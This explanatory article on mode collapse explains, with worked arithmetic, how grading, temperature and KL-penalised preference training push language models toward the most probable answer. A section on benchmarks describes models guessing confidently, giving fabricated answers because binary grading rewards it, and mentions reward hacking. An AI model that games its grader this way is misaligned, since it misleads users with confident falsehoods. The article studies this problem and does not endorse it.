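# Why language models default to the most probable group when a request leaves the group open

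## What happens when a request leaves a category open?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer many requests that leave out something the answer needs. "What is the emergency number?" leaves out the country, and the number is 911 in the United States, 999 in Britain and 000 in Australia. "Write a story about a doctor" leaves out the doctor's gender and nationality, but the doctor will probably have a name, which usually brings a gender and a hint of nationality. "Translate this into Portuguese" leaves out the variety of Portuguese, so if the text mentions a train, the translation has to use either *trem*, the Brazilian word, or *comboio*, the word used in Portugal.

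Country, nationality, gender and dialect are underdetermined in these requests, meaning that the answer needs or implies a particular one but the request does not specify which. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Location Not Found* that people routinely leave out whatever seems obvious. This mostly works between people. A Londoner who asks another Londoner for the emergency number, for example, plainly wants 999. A model often has only the words to go on, and the answer it gives without a cue about the category is its default.

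When a request leaves a category open, models tuned as assistants often choose the same member nearly every time, even when several would do equally well. Researchers call this mode collapse. A single default answer is rarely a problem, but the lack of variety becomes one across many answers.

### One answer is one draw

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A whole answer is therefore a random draw from an enormous set of possible answers. If a request asks for a story about a doctor without specifying nationality, the probability of each nationality is the total probability of all the stories in which the doctor has that nationality. These totals make up the model's distribution over nationalities,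 and the nationality with the highest probability is called the mode.

Suppose a category has four members, A, B, C and D, whose shares in the model's training text are 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. A is the mode. If 100 people send the same request and the model keeps this distribution, about 55 get A, 20 get B, 15 get C and 10 get D. A collapsed model might return A to 97 of them and B, C and D to one person each.

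None of these people could tell the two models apart, because each person sees only one answer, which is most often A under either model, and A is a good answer. Even ten answers are too few to distinguish them, since a model that keeps the distribution will still produce no D in about a third of batches of that size.

Entropy puts a number on the spread. Multiply each share $p_i$ by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign:

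$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For the four shares this gives 0.33 + 0.32 + 0.28 + 0.23, or about 1.17. This figure is hard to interpret by itself, so ecologists, who have the same problem with species in a habitat, convert it into an effective number by taking the exponential, $e^{H}$. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) describes a system with effective number *h* as being as diverse as one with *h* equally common species. In the example, $e^{1.17}$ is about 3.2. Because A is so common, the four-member category is only about as diverse as one with slightly more than three equally common members.

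| Answers out of 100 (A / B / C / D) | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 (equal shares) | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| 55 / 20 / 15 / 10 (distribution kept) | 1.17 | 3.2 |
| 97 / 1 / 1 / 1 (collapsed) | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 (fully collapsed) | 0 | 1.0 |

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) extends the effective number to material without labelled groups, such as stories and essays. A program first rates how similar each pair of items is. Completely dissimilar items then each count as one, while near-copies together count as hardly more than one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) applied this score to 16 answers per request from Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The score fell from about 3.4 in the model before it was tuned as an assistant to about 1.8 in the finished versions.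 These scores concern the overall meaning of answers rather than a single category such as nationality, but the drop is of the same kind as in the table.

An effective number measures how much variety there is, but not whether the right members have the right shares. If D had the 55 per cent and A the 10, the effective number would still be 3.2.

Some software skips the random draw and takes the most probable token at every step. Even a model that matched its data perfectly would then over-represent the common members of a category, according to *ForTIFAI* (2025), a paper on training with generated text.

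### From base model to assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, and most companies don't publish the details. Olmo 3 is useful because its developers released the data and intermediate models from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence.

The model starts as a base model, which learns only to predict the next token, in this case over nearly six trillion tokens of text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with four more questions, as on an exam sheet. This training discourages collapse because the penalty at each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the four-member example, a model that predicts the true shares has an average penalty of 1.17. A model that puts 97 per cent on A and one per cent on each of the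 others has an average penalty of 2.09, because it receives a large penalty whenever one of the others comes next.

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. People write some of these examples, and other models generate many of them. Olmo 3 Think, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step before it answers, trained on about 2.3 million examples from two other models.

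Preference training uses comparisons instead of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request, and a second model (the reward model) learns from their choices to score answers. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Both methods penalise the language model for moving far from its starting version.

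Olmo 3's developers used DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a maths problem with a known solution or code that has to pass tests.

No stage after the first requires the model to match the proportions of each group in the original text. SFT teaches a distribution, but it is the distribution in the example answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning score answers one by one, so a hundred stories about the same sort of doctor can each earn top marks. A rater who compares two stories sees only two doctors and cannot judge the mix across a hundred stories.

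Calibration is at risk, meaning the agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often the corresponding answers are right or occur. When a question has one correct answer, about 80 per cent of the answers to which a calibrated model gives 80 per cent probability should be correct. When a category is open, each group's share of the model's answers should match its share of a reference distribution. If D makes up 10 per cent of that distribution, a calibrated model produces D in 10 per cent of its answers. Somebody has to choose the reference distribution. Doctors in English-language fiction have very different nationalities from doctors in the world's hospitals, so a model calibrated to one will be poorly calibrated to the other.

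### What mode collapse is easily confused with

Mode collapse can appear in one model after one round of post-training, whereas model collapse develops over generations of models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation trains on text that earlier ones generated. Rare content disappears first, and in the end the output bears little resemblance to the original data. Chance alone can cause this. Suppose a second model learns the four shares from just 20 answers of the first. About one time in eight, those answers contain no D, so the second model does not learn to produce it. If every model in the chain trains only on the output of the one before, a single member eventually remains. Each member's chance of being the one that remains equals its original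 share, which is 55 per cent for A and 10 per cent for D.

The literature has made the confusion worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, one of which (the loss or blurring of modes in the real data) is sometimes called "mode collapse". They also argue that the most alarming forecasts rest on the unrealistic assumption that developers discard all earlier data at each round. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which keeping the older data, real and generated, prevented complete collapse. The two problems can still occur together in practice, since developers often fine-tune on answers from other models, and those answers lack variety if the source model's output is narrow.

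Negative stereotyping is a different fault, which concerns how a model describes a group once the group is in the text. For example, a request for a story about a Nigerian doctor may yield an incompetent character. Under mode collapse, every story may be flattering, but a Nigerian doctor never appears unless the request asks for one. An audit that names each group and inspects the descriptions will miss this absence, because its requests no longer leave the group open.

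A model that leaves out an answer may still be able to give it. Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish what a model can answer from what it answers unprompted. In their example, a model asked in Indonesian for the legal drinking age, with no country named, may give the American age even if it can give Indonesia's. If the correct answer appears when the question is repeated with the country named, the model had the information but didn't use it by default. In their test of questions that leave out the country, such as what the emergency number is, the answers lean towards the United States even in other languages.

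### Where the term comes from

The term "mode collapse" was used for image generators before it was used for chatbots. A generative adversarial network, a method for producing images, uses two competing neural networks. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator tries to tell those pictures from real ones. Ian Goodfellow, one of the method's inventors, describes mode collapse in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) as the generator turning many different random inputs into the same output. He wrote that complete collapse was rare but partial collapse was common, such as a batch of images showing the same dog from several angles. The generator does well by converging on whatever the discriminator currently rates as most likely to be real. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the name refers to the generator reproducing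 only some of the data's several modes. "Mode" there means any peak in a distribution, while in the four-member example it means only the highest.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) did much to popularise the term "mode collapse" among people who work with language models. It is a forum post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, who did the work at Conjecture. janus compared OpenAI's davinci, a base model, with text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model gave nearly the same noncommittal reply each time, with many tokens at a probability above 99 per cent. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while the tuned model leaned heavily towards 97. The tuned model's ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to davinci's, which suggests that tuning can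 do more than strengthen a preference the base model already had.

The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Within two weeks janus corrected this in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, explaining that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A commenter pointed to a description OpenAI had published in the meantime. The company had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score. In March 2023, another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the random-number request on text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF, and found that the answers did not pile up on 97.

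One commenter found that text-davinci-003 was far harder to steer than its predecessor when it wrote poetry, and argued that next-token probabilities are the wrong thing to measure. The commenter cited an anecdote from janus's post about a model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard towards positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Because the wording along the way could vary a good deal, measuring one token at a time might show nothing odd.

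The term "mode collapse" now covers any loss of variety after post-training, whichever method causes it. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the essayist Gwern's website, lists both instruction-tuning and RLHF among the causes. It was hard to tell which was responsible in OpenAI's early models because outsiders could not see the training data. The Olmo 3 models are open, so Karouzos and colleagues could follow two versions through the same sequence of methods on different data. The Think version lost most of its variety at SFT, while the version for direct answers lost considerably more than Think did at DPO. This suggests that the training data contributes to the loss as well as the method.

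## Why would a model that learned a spread of answers give the most likely one?

A model can favour the most likely answer without any training on human preferences, although mode collapse is mostly blamed on post-training. Even when the model has learned the correct share for each answer, the way developers score answers and the way software draws tokens both favour the most likely one.

### Two scores with different best strategies

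Suppose that each request has one right answer from the same four-member category, but the request doesn't identify it. A is right for 55 per cent of requests, B for 20, C for 15 and D for 10. The emergency-number question is like this, because the person asking is in one particular country.

A base model trains on log loss, the logarithmic penalty from the previous section. If the true shares are $p_i$ and the model's are $q_i$, the average penalty is

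$$L(q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$$

This penalty is lowest when the model's shares equal the true ones. Moving a small amount of probability from A to D raises the penalty by $p_A/q_A$ times that amount and lowers it by $p_D/q_D$ times that amount, so a move in one direction or the other reduces the penalty until the two ratios are equal. In the collapsed model, with 97 per cent on A and 1 per cent on each of the others, the ratios are 0.57 for A and 10 for D. Moving probability back to D therefore lowers the penalty by nearly 18 times as much as it raises it.

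*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar argument to explain why base models tend to be calibrated. If scaling the probabilities of a group of outputs up or down would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum. The paper cites GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

Now grade the same model on one answer per request, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Its average score is

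$$S(q) = \sum_i p_i q_i$$

Suppose the correct answer is group A 55 per cent of the time, and three other groups 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the time. A model that answers in proportion to these shares scores 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10², or 37.5 per cent, while a model that always names A scores 55 per cent. Psychologists call the first strategy probability matching and the second maximising, and people in guessing experiments often match even though it lowers their score.

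| Strategy | Average log loss (lower is better) | Right-or-wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in proportion (55 / 20 / 15 / 10) | 1.17 | 37.5% |
| Collapsed (97 / 1 / 1 / 1) | 2.09 | 53.8% |
| Always A | infinite | 55% |

Each percentage point of probability that moves from D to A adds 0.45 points to the right-or-wrong score, however much A already has, so the score keeps rising until A has 100 per cent. Log loss discourages going that far, because a model that gives D no probability incurs an infinite penalty the first time D comes up.

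Developers also train models on right-or-wrong scores, for instance in reinforcement learning on maths problems. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) observes that such training can leave a model with much of its probability on single outputs. The paper contrasts this with rewards built on proper scoring rules, such as log loss, under which a model scores best by reporting its true probabilities.

### What temperature does to the leader

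A model with the right shares may still not deliver them, because most software lets the operator set a temperature $T$, which reshapes the probabilities before each draw:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the shares unchanged. A temperature of 0.6 raises each share to the power 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which turns 0.55 into 0.369, 0.20 into 0.068, 0.15 into 0.042 and 0.10 into 0.022. These add up to about 0.501, so A's share of the answers rises from 55 to 74 per cent without any change to the model itself.

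| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44% | 23% | 19% | 14% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 0.6 | 74% | 14% | 8% | 4% | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% | 1.3 |
| Near 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

The table assumes that a single token decides the category, but temperature acts on individual tokens rather than whole categories. Suppose the model expresses nationality through a character's surname, and A's 55 per cent consists of eleven surnames at 5 per cent each, while B, C and D have one surname each. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, then returns B every time. At a temperature of 0.6, A falls to about 36 per cent. The default can therefore be a group that is not the most common, because its probability is concentrated on one word.

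Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of decoding directly in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*. They compared random sampling with beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and looks for a highly probable complete one. From German into English, sampling produced "she" in 35 per cent of the places where the human translation had it, and beam search in 4 per cent. To give both systems the same overall quality score, they stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data, which may explain some of the difference. But their fully trained models also drifted towards the more common pronoun as the temperature fell. In translations into German, that pronoun was *sie*, which can mean "she", "they" or "you", so the drift favoured the feminine form. Search therefore seems to favour the more common pronoun, whatever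 its gender.

Translation developers still had a good reason to use search, because it raised the fully trained model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 14 points. Less variety also does not always mean more measured bias. In *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021), beam search was the least diverse of four decoding methods and, on some of the metrics, the least biased.

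Raising the temperature can restore some of the spread that a low one removes, but it can also make invalid answers more likely. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, asked an instruction-tuned Olmo 3 model for strings of random digits. Every string was equally valid, yet a few had probabilities orders of magnitude above the rest. Raising the temperature spread the digits out, but it also shifted more and more probability to output that wasn't a string of digits.

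They also report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly answers "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Valparaíso is surely not the city that the training text mentions most. Sharpening can raise the probability of an answer that is already the most likely, but something else must have made Valparaíso the most likely one. Since these are all tuned models, post-training is an obvious possible cause.

### One early word settles the rest

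A model makes thousands of random draws to write a 2,000-word story, but just one of them may determine the doctor's nationality. Once the opening line has introduced Dr Lindqvist, the model takes that name into account when predicting every later word, and a childhood in Uppsala becomes far more likely than one in Lagos. The wording can vary a great deal from story to story even if the doctor is Swedish in every one.

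*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls such points forking tokens, meaning points where swapping one token for another probable one substantially changes the rest of the text. For example, a story can develop differently depending on whether the model draws "hotel" or "spaceship". The paper also raises the possibility that models don't plan a final answer in advance and in effect settle the outcome as they draw each token. If that is right, a model can arrive at a nationality without choosing one directly, because the likely surname it draws implies one.

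At these forks, a model can favour a word just because it is common. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example from a small Llama model working on a maths problem about a birthday party. After "There are 4 friends", the most probable token was a comma, and the solution left out the host. When the researchers reduced the model's bias towards common tokens, "invited" became the most probable token and the solution included the host. They chose this example as one of three illustrations, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

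A character involves several open choices, and the effects multiply. Suppose a story makes three independent choices, each among four options with probabilities of 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the character has the most likely option in all three choices in 17 per cent of stories. At 0.6, this rises to 40 per cent, while the frequency of characters with the least likely option in all three falls from one story in 1,000 to about one in 12,600.

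Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised model whose token probabilities fall off geometrically. They measure diversity as the effective number of valid answers the model gives, divided by the number that exist. If nearly all the output has to be valid, each point with more than one valid continuation cuts the maximum diversity roughly in half, so ten such points leave about a thousandth of it. Real token probabilities only roughly follow this pattern, so the compounding matters more than the exact rate.

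Spotting a collapse takes more stories rather than longer ones, because a story usually contains a single draw of the nationality. Twenty answers of A in a row are strong evidence of collapse, because a model that keeps the distribution produces such a run in about one of every 156,000 batches, while the collapsed model does so in more than half. Measuring a rare member's share takes more answers. If D's true share is 10 per cent, even a batch of 100 answers will usually contain anywhere from 4 to 16 Ds.

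### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, mark each answer separately as right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models keep making things up. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their formal claim covers any binary grader, meaning one that gives each answer 1 or 0 and always gives 0 to "I don't know". Whatever the model believes about which answers the grader will accept, abstaining is never among the best responses, because it always scores 0. Every grader accepts at least one real answer, and the number of possible answers is finite, so at least one answer has some chance of being right and an expected score above 0. Even a random birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher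 expected score than abstaining. The claim doesn't specify which guess is best, but since an answer's expected score is its probability of being right, the best guess is the mode, the most probable answer.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and one gave partial credit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that *Nature* published in 2026, shows how ranking by accuracy can put a model first even when it gives more wrong answers. On 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's top-ranked o4-mini was right on 20.6 per cent and wrong on 76.8 per cent, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0 per cent, wrong on 20.8 per cent, and declined to answer the rest.

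One proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than $t$ confident. In the running example, A is right 55 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 1 point, naming A scores 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10 on average, which is still better than the 0 for abstaining. With a penalty of 3 points, it scores 0.55 − 1.35, or −0.80 on average, so the model does better to ask which country the person is in.

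Training can teach a model something about when to abstain, although Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the whole diagnosis in *Incentives or Ontology?*. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, can only continue text and has no internal signal of what it doesn't know, so no reward can teach it when to abstain. But *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training that gave an 8-billion-parameter model the full reward for expressing uncertainty as well as for being right. On one set of questions, the model then abstained 55 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22 to 40 per cent. It could not have chosen which questions to answer that well without a usable signal of its own uncertainty.

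Stating the penalty in the prompt works less well than training on it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced abstention very slightly, when it should have increased it. The four frontier models in the *Nature* paper did abstain more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four would have scored higher by never answering.

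Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of made-up answers, but their theoretical analysis doesn't separate the two empirically, as noted in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026).

### When no single answer is right

Kalai and colleagues leave ambiguous requests out of their definition of an error because the prompt and the answer alone don't reveal that the model misunderstood. In their example, a person asks a question about phones, meaning landlines, and the model assumes they mean mobile phones.

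The same arithmetic applies to the emergency number, where one answer is right but the request doesn't show which. The relevant figure, though, is now each country's share of the people asking, or of the questions in the test, which may differ from its share of the training text. If most of a benchmark's questions are written for the United States without saying so, a model scores best on that benchmark by always answering for the United States, wherever its users live.

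The argument mostly fails for the story about a doctor. Every nationality is acceptable, so a right-or-wrong grader gives them all full marks, and a model that always picks the same one scores as well as a model that keeps the spread. Abstaining makes no sense either, because the story needs a doctor. Binary grading therefore can't explain why the doctor always comes from the same country, though it doesn't prevent this.

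Even a slight preference in the grader's scores breaks the tie. Suppose the grader gives stories with an A doctor 0.81 on average and all other stories 0.80. A model that keeps the spread then averages 0.8055, while one that always writes A averages 0.81. The average score again rises in a straight line with the share of A stories, so the best strategy is to write A every time, unless something else in the training counteracts this.

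## How does training on human preferences narrow the spread?

If only the scores mattered, even a slight preference for A stories would make a model write about an A doctor every time. Developers limit this effect by penalising the model for moving away from the reference model, the version that preference training starts from. The final spread depends on the balance between the scores and the penalty, which can be calculated exactly for an idealised model.

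### What the penalty allows

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the reference model gives member $i$ of a category the share $\rho_i$ and the trained model gives it $\pi_i$, the divergence is

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_i \pi_i \ln \frac{\pi_i}{\rho_i}$$

This is zero when the two models have the same shares. If the reference model has the shares 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent and the trained model always picks A, it is ln(1/0.55), or about 0.60. Training then looks for the shares that maximise

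$$J(\pi) = \sum_i \pi_i r_i - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for member $i$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If A stories score 0.81 and the rest 0.80, as before, always picking A earns 0.0045 more than keeping the reference shares but costs 0.60β. At β = 0.1 the cost is 0.06, so collapse is a bad bargain. At β = 0.001 it is only 0.0006, and always picking A beats keeping the spread.

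The best shares lie somewhere between these two extremes. To find them, move a sliver of probability from member $j$ to member $i$. For each unit moved, $J$ changes by

$$\left(r_i - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_i}{\rho_i}\right) - \left(r_j - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_j}{\rho_j}\right)$$

If this is not zero, a move in one direction or the other raises $J$, so the shares are not yet the best ones. At the optimum the bracket must have the same value for every member, and solving for $\pi_i$ gives

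$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{Z}\, \rho_i \, e^{r_i/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the shares add up to 100 per cent. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), which derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, describes it as an exponential tilt of the original model by the reward. In the example, the tilt takes A from 55 to 57.5 per cent at β = 0.1 and to 99.996 per cent at β = 0.001. (β means little without the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.)

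*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and notes that people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that maximising reward alone ends with all the probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They called this distribution collapse, and at the time the KL penalty seemed to prevent it. They showed that training with the penalty amounts to a Bayesian update: the reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. They took this to explain why penalised training keeps the fluency and diversity of the original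 model.

The equivalence holds but doesn't guarantee diversity, because a posterior can be extremely narrow if the evidence is strong enough. The parameter β sets how strong the evidence is.

### How a slim majority becomes a large one

To turn raters' comparisons into rewards, RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

$$p = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}$$

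The difference between the two rewards is then the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. An 80/20 preference gives a reward gap of 1.39, and a 52/48 preference a gap of 0.08.

Putting that gap into the optimum gives the result that Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove for two competing answers:

$$\pi(y) \propto \rho(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

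Training multiplies the reference share by the raters' share raised to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues say β usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.1, so 1/β is between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the trained model's shares are as follows.

| Raters' preference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| 51 / 49 | 51 / 49 | 60 / 40 | 98.2 / 1.8 |
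| 52 / 48 | 52 / 48 | 69 / 31 | 99.97 / 0.03 |
| 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 98.3 / 1.7 | nearly 100 / 0 |
| 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 | about a million to one | nearly 100 / 0 |

In Bayesian terms, β = 0.1 treats one split of opinion as if ten independent groups of raters had all split the same way. That is reasonable if the raters are looking for a fact and sometimes get it wrong, since ten independent 80/20 votes for the same answer would be overwhelming evidence. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. Raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the preference data they used, much of that disagreement is probably noise, and some overweighting of the majority helps correct for it. But if 48 per cent of raters simply like the other story better, their disagreement is not an error to correct.

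For more than two answers, $p$ becomes the share of people who like an answer best. The paper's example is a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, with imagined support of 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent for four policies. If the reference model gives the four policies equal probability, a model trained at β = 0.1 picks the leading policy 99.996 per cent of the time.

They also claim that where a person has no strong preference, for example between two synonyms, training would remove variety and make the model pick one nearly every time. This holds when β is 0.01 but is too strong for part of their range. When β is 0.1, a 52/48 preference still leaves the less popular word with 31 per cent of the uses. If the preference is exactly tied, training doesn't change the balance between the two words at any β.

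Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO, which has the same optimum as RLHF, and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model kept returning to the same name, gender and family relationship. Both stories they print feature a Dr Amelia looking after her father. They started from an instruction-tuned model, so some of this repetition may predate the DPO.

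Each group's share in the reference model matters as well as the raters' preferences. Suppose A has 55 per cent and D has 10, and raters prefer D stories to A stories by 52 to 48. At β = 0.1, D rises from 15 to 29 per cent of the A and D stories combined, so A stays ahead. At β = 0.01, D takes 99.8 per cent. A and D have equal shares when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log-probability, here 0.08/1.70, or about 0.047. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derive this crossover in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and test it in a small simulation. They predicted that the favourite would switch at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

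Preference training can turn an answer that was rare in the reference model into the default. This may help explain GPT-5.5's habit of naming Valparaíso as its random city. If a reference model named Tokyo a thousand times as often as Valparaíso, a 52/48 preference for Valparaíso would reverse the order at β = 0.01, because (52/48)¹⁰⁰ is about 3,000. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the rewards, so outsiders can't confirm whether anything like this happened.

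Some developers compound the effect by training in several rounds, resetting the reference model to the latest version before each new round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ such rounds with the same rewards have the same optimum as one round with β divided by $k$. Three rounds at β = 0.1 would turn 52/48 into 92/8. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score, but true quality was significantly higher with resets than with one low β.

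### Does a nonzero probability prevent collapse?

Some papers still present the penalty as a safeguard against mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a corollary titled "Avoidance of Mode Collapse", which argues that because $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero, every answer the reference model could give keeps some probability, so the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

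The first half is correct, since the optimum never removes an answer unless the reference model had already done so. But an 80/20 preference at β = 0.1 leaves the minority answer a probability of about one in a million, and a person would need around 727,000 attempts for an even chance of seeing it. A user could not tell this apart from zero, so the corollary puts no useful lower limit on how often a rare answer appears.

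A larger β protects rare answers, but it also protects bad ones. Suppose raters prefer a coherent story to a garbled one by 99 to 1, and the reference model writes both equally often. At β = 1, the 52/48 preference between nationalities stays at 52/48, but one story in a hundred is still garbled. At β = 0.1, the garbled stories almost disappear, but the preference between nationalities grows to 69/31. β controls both effects, and developers mostly choose it to reduce garbled output.

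### Raters prefer the familiar

None of this explains why raters would favour the group that is already the most common. If their tastes were unrelated to frequency, amplification would produce arbitrary defaults, and D would win about as often as A except where the reference shares determined the default.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters like familiar text. They point to several findings in psychology, among them that people come to like what they have often seen (the mere-exposure effect) and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. They call the result typicality bias and model the reward for an answer $y$ as

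$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \rho(y)$$

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a request. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\ln \rho(y)$ is its log-probability under the base model, which stands in for how typical the text is. A positive α means that of two equally good answers, raters prefer the more typical.

To test this, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. The more typical answer's odds of being rated more helpful rose by 42 to 47 per cent with each increase of one standard deviation in the typicality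 gap. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, α was slightly lower, between 0.46 and 0.49.

However, two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Raters may find the more typical one more helpful because it is clearer or better organised, so some of the measured α could reflect good judgement rather than bias.

A second check in *Verbalized Sampling* gives weaker evidence. Across five base models and four preference datasets, the base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability 52 to 62 per cent of the time. This comparison doesn't control for the quality of the answers, and in one dataset GPT-4 made the judgements instead of people.

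If the model of typicality bias is right, its consequence follows in one step. Put the biased reward into the KL-penalised optimum, and the extra term becomes $\rho^{\alpha/\beta}$, so that

$$\pi(y) \propto \rho(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, training raises the reference probabilities to the power γ. This is the same operation as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, but it acts on whole answers rather than single tokens and is built into the model. With γ = 3, shares of 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent become 93.1, 4.5, 1.9 and 0.6 per cent.

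The measured α of 0.57 has to be rescaled before it goes into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. In an answer of 200 tokens, the total is 200 times the average, so the matching α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003. Then γ is only 1.03 at β = 0.1 and 1.29 at β = 0.01, where A rises from 55 to about 64 per cent. Without the rescaling, γ would be 6.7 at β = 0.1 and 58 at β = 0.01, and the second value would wrongly imply total collapse.

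The small figure may be wrong too, because it assumes that every token counts equally. Suppose two 200-token stories differ only in the doctor's surname, and the A name is 5.5 times as likely as the D name. By the per-token estimate, raters would prefer the A story by 50.1 to 49.9. But raters may react much more strongly to an unfamiliar name than to an unusual preposition, or they may not care about either. The HelpSteer ratings can't show which, because they cover whole answers. The test supports the idea that raters generally prefer typical text, but it doesn't show how much of the narrowing in any particular category comes from that preference.

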